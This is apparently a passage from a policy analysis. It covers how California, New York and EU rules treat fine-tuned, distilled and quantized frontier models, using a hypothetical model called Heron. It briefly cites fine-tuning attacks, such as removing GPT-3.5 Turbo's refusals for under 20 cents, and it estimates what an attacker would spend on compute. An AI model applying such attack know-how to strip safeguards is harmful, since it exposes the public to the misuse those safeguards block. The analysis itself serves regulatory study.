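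Companies that modify other people's models mostly fall outside the act, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. The drug company that fine-tunes Heron has used far less. If one company trained an open-weight model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another added 2 × 10²⁵, the resulting model would be over the threshold, but on the most natural reading neither company would have used enough to be its frontier developer.

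### The rule California gave up

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, dealt with modified models directly. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it would have required developers of especially advanced systems to carry out risk assessments, overseen by a new state body. It also defined fine-tuning and other changes after training. Under the final version, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would itself have become a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A more lightly altered copy would have counted as a derivative, and the original developer's duties would have extended to it.

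This would have required the developer of an open-weight model to consider, before release, what others could turn the model into with modest training, much as OpenAI chose to do with gpt-oss. One weakness of the rule was that a developer can estimate what others might do with its weights but can't control it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, then set up a working group whose recommendations guided the drafting of SB 53, according to the encyclopedia article *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. SB 53 has no category for derivative models. *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, lists other requirements that SB 53 left out, including annual third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down completely.

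### New York and distilled models

The New York State Assembly's *A. 6453*, an early text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, or any model distilled from such a model. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered distilled models only if the distillation used more than $5 million worth of computing, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

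Hochul signed a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed the distillation rule, the annual independent audit, and the ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the December text, a small model distilled for $8 million from one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have been a frontier model. Under the amended text, it would clearly be one only if its own training passed 10²⁶ operations.

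The early bill also required a developer to describe how its testing assessed whether a model could be "misused, modified, combined with other software" or used to create another model in a dangerous way. Of these legal texts, this requirement comes closest to OpenAI's 2023 promise, since the most direct way to find out whether someone could modify a model dangerously is to try to do so. The amended act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains no such requirement.

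The remaining provisions are nearly the same as California's. Fine-tuning counts towards the threshold, and developers must publish a report on a "substantially modified" version, a term neither law defines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

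A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could define "substantially modified" without a new act. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to certain definitions, such as "frontier model", and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Congress could also override both laws. In March 2026, Cooley reported that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws.

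### When a modifier becomes a provider in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The act doesn't specify when someone who alters a model takes over as its provider, the company responsible for it.

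The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) clarify how the law applies to modified models. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They distinguish between changes made by a model's provider and changes made by others.

If a provider modifies its model, or someone does so on its behalf, the result is still the same model. The model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes all later development. The Commission defines a model broadly because techniques such as distillation and quantization make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Heron Code is therefore still Heron, and the developer must assess and reduce Heron's systemic risks throughout its lifecycle. Heron Mini probably is too, although this is less certain if the developer gave it its own large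 pre-training run.

An outsider who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that it took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Training Heron took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is 3 × 10²⁵. Suppose the drug company uploads 5,000 records of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each and trains on them three times, or 15 million tokens in total. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, so if Heron has a trillion weights, the job takes about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations. The company would have to do more than 300,000 times as much training to become a provider.

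A well-funded attacker would probably also fall short of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If a chip does 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the top speed of an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and costs two dollars an hour, reaching that total would take 8.3 million chip-hours and cost about $17 million. The attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study had a seven-figure budget.

If the outsider doesn't know how much computing power the original model took and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other models. Reaching the higher threshold would cost about $1.9 million on the same assumptions. A firm that spent $5 million retraining Heron would therefore become a provider if it couldn't estimate the size of the original run, but not if Heron's developer had told it.

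A modifier that becomes a provider usually has to document only its own changes and the data it used. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the full duties for such models, including model evaluations.

### What the one-third test misses

Computing power is a poor measure of some dangerous changes. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than 20 cents. A similar change to a more capable model could greatly affect its risk while using far less computing power than the one-third threshold. The Commission calls that figure indicative, so it could in principle treat a modification below it as significant. But its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and gives the one-third test as the circumstance.

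The Commission justifies the threshold by arguing that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk, so the modifier has to assess it. This suggests that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should allow for them. The guidelines don't draw that conclusion, but if the inference is right, Heron's developer is responsible for considering nearly every modification that customers and strangers will make to the model. It could hardly do this well without fine-tuning and testing some copies itself.

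A footnote in the guidelines may extend the developer's duty to versions that customers make through its fine-tuning service. Whether the original provider or the customer has modified a model depends on the case, and the Commission says that who controls the weights may be an important factor. On a hosted service the developer controls them, so the drug company's version of Heron might legally be the developer's own modification, and part of the model whose risks the developer must keep assessing. All 3,000 customer-tuned versions of Heron would then fall within the developer's duty, although a sensible assessment would assess them in groups.

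### The Code of Practice

AI companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which outside experts drafted. Its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only models with systemic risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix, which requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise the chance of underestimating a model, and to match the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. The examples include fine-tuning, along with prompting, tools and extra computing per answer.

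This closely resembles OpenAI's version 2, which also names fine-tuning as an example and ties the effort to the attacker. But outsiders can use evidence to argue about whether a signatory's testing is "state of the art". If other developers routinely trained copies of their hosted models on dangerous tasks, a signatory would find it harder to justify not doing the same. A signatory must also explain to the EU's AI Office, in a Model Report, how it elicited the model, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can ask for more. By contrast, when Adler checked OpenAI's 2023 promise, he had only what the company had chosen to publish.

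The chapter also requires safety mitigations to withstand adversarial pressure such as "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking", taking into account how the company releases the model. Signatories must leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and later improvements in capability, though Samwald and colleagues give no figure for it. They must also give outside evaluators who monitor a model after release access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The version with the fewest safeguards would usually be one that doesn't refuse requests, and nobody has to train it on a dangerous task.

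For updates, signatories commit to running lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. They choose these points and must justify them. Suggested bases include time, training compute and changes in user access, so a company could adopt something like OpenAI's old rule of retesting whenever effective compute doubled. The Model Report must also describe the versions on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ, so a signatory can't leave out Heron Mini and Heron Code.

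A company can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, whether a model qualifies depends partly on comparable benchmark performance, and a qualifying model can be exempt from independent outside evaluation. The company must justify its claim that the model qualifies in its Model Report.

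The claim should be easy to support for Heron Mini if it scores below Heron on every relevant test. The developer would struggle to support it for Heron Bio, which scored 62 on laboratory troubleshooting when its parent scored 58, provided the developer ran a biology benchmark. OpenAI's footnote on derived models reaches a similar result for Heron Mini, but it exempts a derived model unless there is reason to think the model has improved, while the Code requires the company to have evidence before it can claim the exemption.

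### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI added in May 2026 serves as both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the framework that the Code requires. It contains two provisions on modified models.

In one commitment, OpenAI says it will reassess a model's risks and update its Model Report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting those risks "has been materially undermined". It gives the example of capabilities that change materially "through further post-training". This wording covers Heron Code directly, and it applies to each model according to how training changed it, whatever the company calls the result. However, OpenAI limits the commitment to models subject to the EU's AI Act.

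OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report for its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary in any of three cases:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code

The first exception works well for a series of small updates. In the example of Heron's four updates, the developer must compare the latest version with the one in the last report, so it will find the whole gain. The exception for upcoming releases is more generous. OpenAI released new or updated models in July, September, October and November 2026, so at many six-monthly reviews it could point to a launch within the month. The older model may stay on sale with its old report long after that launch.

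The other provision is about lighter evaluations, which OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run at suitable trigger points. These "may include" the release of an updated model. Under the Code, signatories *will* run them. OpenAI could still meet the Code in practice, and it has published new test results with several of its recent updates. But its own text would allow it to release an update without a new evaluation.

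OpenAI's framework also doesn't use the phrase "substantially modified". SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it determines when a model has been substantially modified, and the framework comes closest to doing so in its passage on report updates. OpenAI limits that passage to models under European law, so it is hard to tell which test the company applies in California. The omission matters because the legislature left developers to define the term.

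The newer document adds a regular review and a report to a regulator to what the voluntary Preparedness Framework provides, but it covers fewer models because it applies only to those above the legal computing thresholds or otherwise classed as having systemic risk. Coverage under the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on computing power.

### How far the laws reach

The table shows who is responsible for each kind of modified model, assuming the original was large enough for the law to cover. New York's rules will be nearly the same as California's.

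| Modified model | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned by the developer | Same model, so the developer must keep assessing it | Report if the developer considers it substantially modified |
| Distilled by the developer | Usually the same model | Unclear if its own training is below 10²⁶ operations |
| Quantized by the developer | Same model | Probably no new report |
| Tuned by a customer on the developer's service | Possibly the developer's responsibility | No duty on an ordinary customer; unclear for the developer |
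| Altered by a stranger with the weights | Modifier responsible above a third of the original compute | No duty unless the stranger is a frontier developer |

The computing thresholds leave out some important models. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, that is about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is well below California's threshold and slightly below the European one if only that run counts. The European Commission could still designate such a model as having systemic risk. OpenAI fine-tuned the model for testing because of its own policy and the nature of the release.

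Versions made for government may also be exempt. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, and it does not count harm from lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk. An intelligence agency's contract for a less restricted version of Heron Code could therefore rule out a public report on it.

### What the laws restore

No law in force explicitly requires a developer to train a copy of a model on a dangerous task and test it. The Code comes closest, because signatories must match the methods of a realistic attacker. It probably requires fine-tuned test versions when a company releases the weights of a model with systemic risk. For hosted models, people still disagree about whether the risk of theft and the availability of fine-tuning services make such testing necessary, though a regulator can now take part.

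The laws better address Adler's other complaint, that OpenAI hadn't announced the change. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The Code requires a changelog that explains how and why a signatory has updated its framework. If these rules had applied to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and the change was material, OpenAI would have had to explain why it was dropping the promise. But OpenAI has chosen the Frontier Governance Framework as its legal compliance document, so it could make a similar change to the Preparedness Framework today without clearly triggering either rule.

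SB 53 may also discourage promises like the one OpenAI made in 2023. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI put "we will be running them" into the Frontier Governance Framework and then skipped the fine-tuned test version for one model, California's attorney general could sue. The penalty is small for a company of OpenAI's size, but its lawyers would still have a reason to write that it "may" run an evaluation, which leaves little to breach.

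SB 53 also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them, including in voluntary documents. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that publicly promised to make fine-tuned versions for testing but never intended to could be in breach.

There has been little time for enforcement. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and New York's act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. In Europe, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not issue fines until 2 August 2026. It spent the first year working with companies that had signed the Code. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. These include the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families and o4-mini, which customers have been fine-tuning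 through OpenAI and Microsoft. No court or regulator appears to have decided yet what counts as a substantial modification, or to have penalised a developer for failing to test a modified model.
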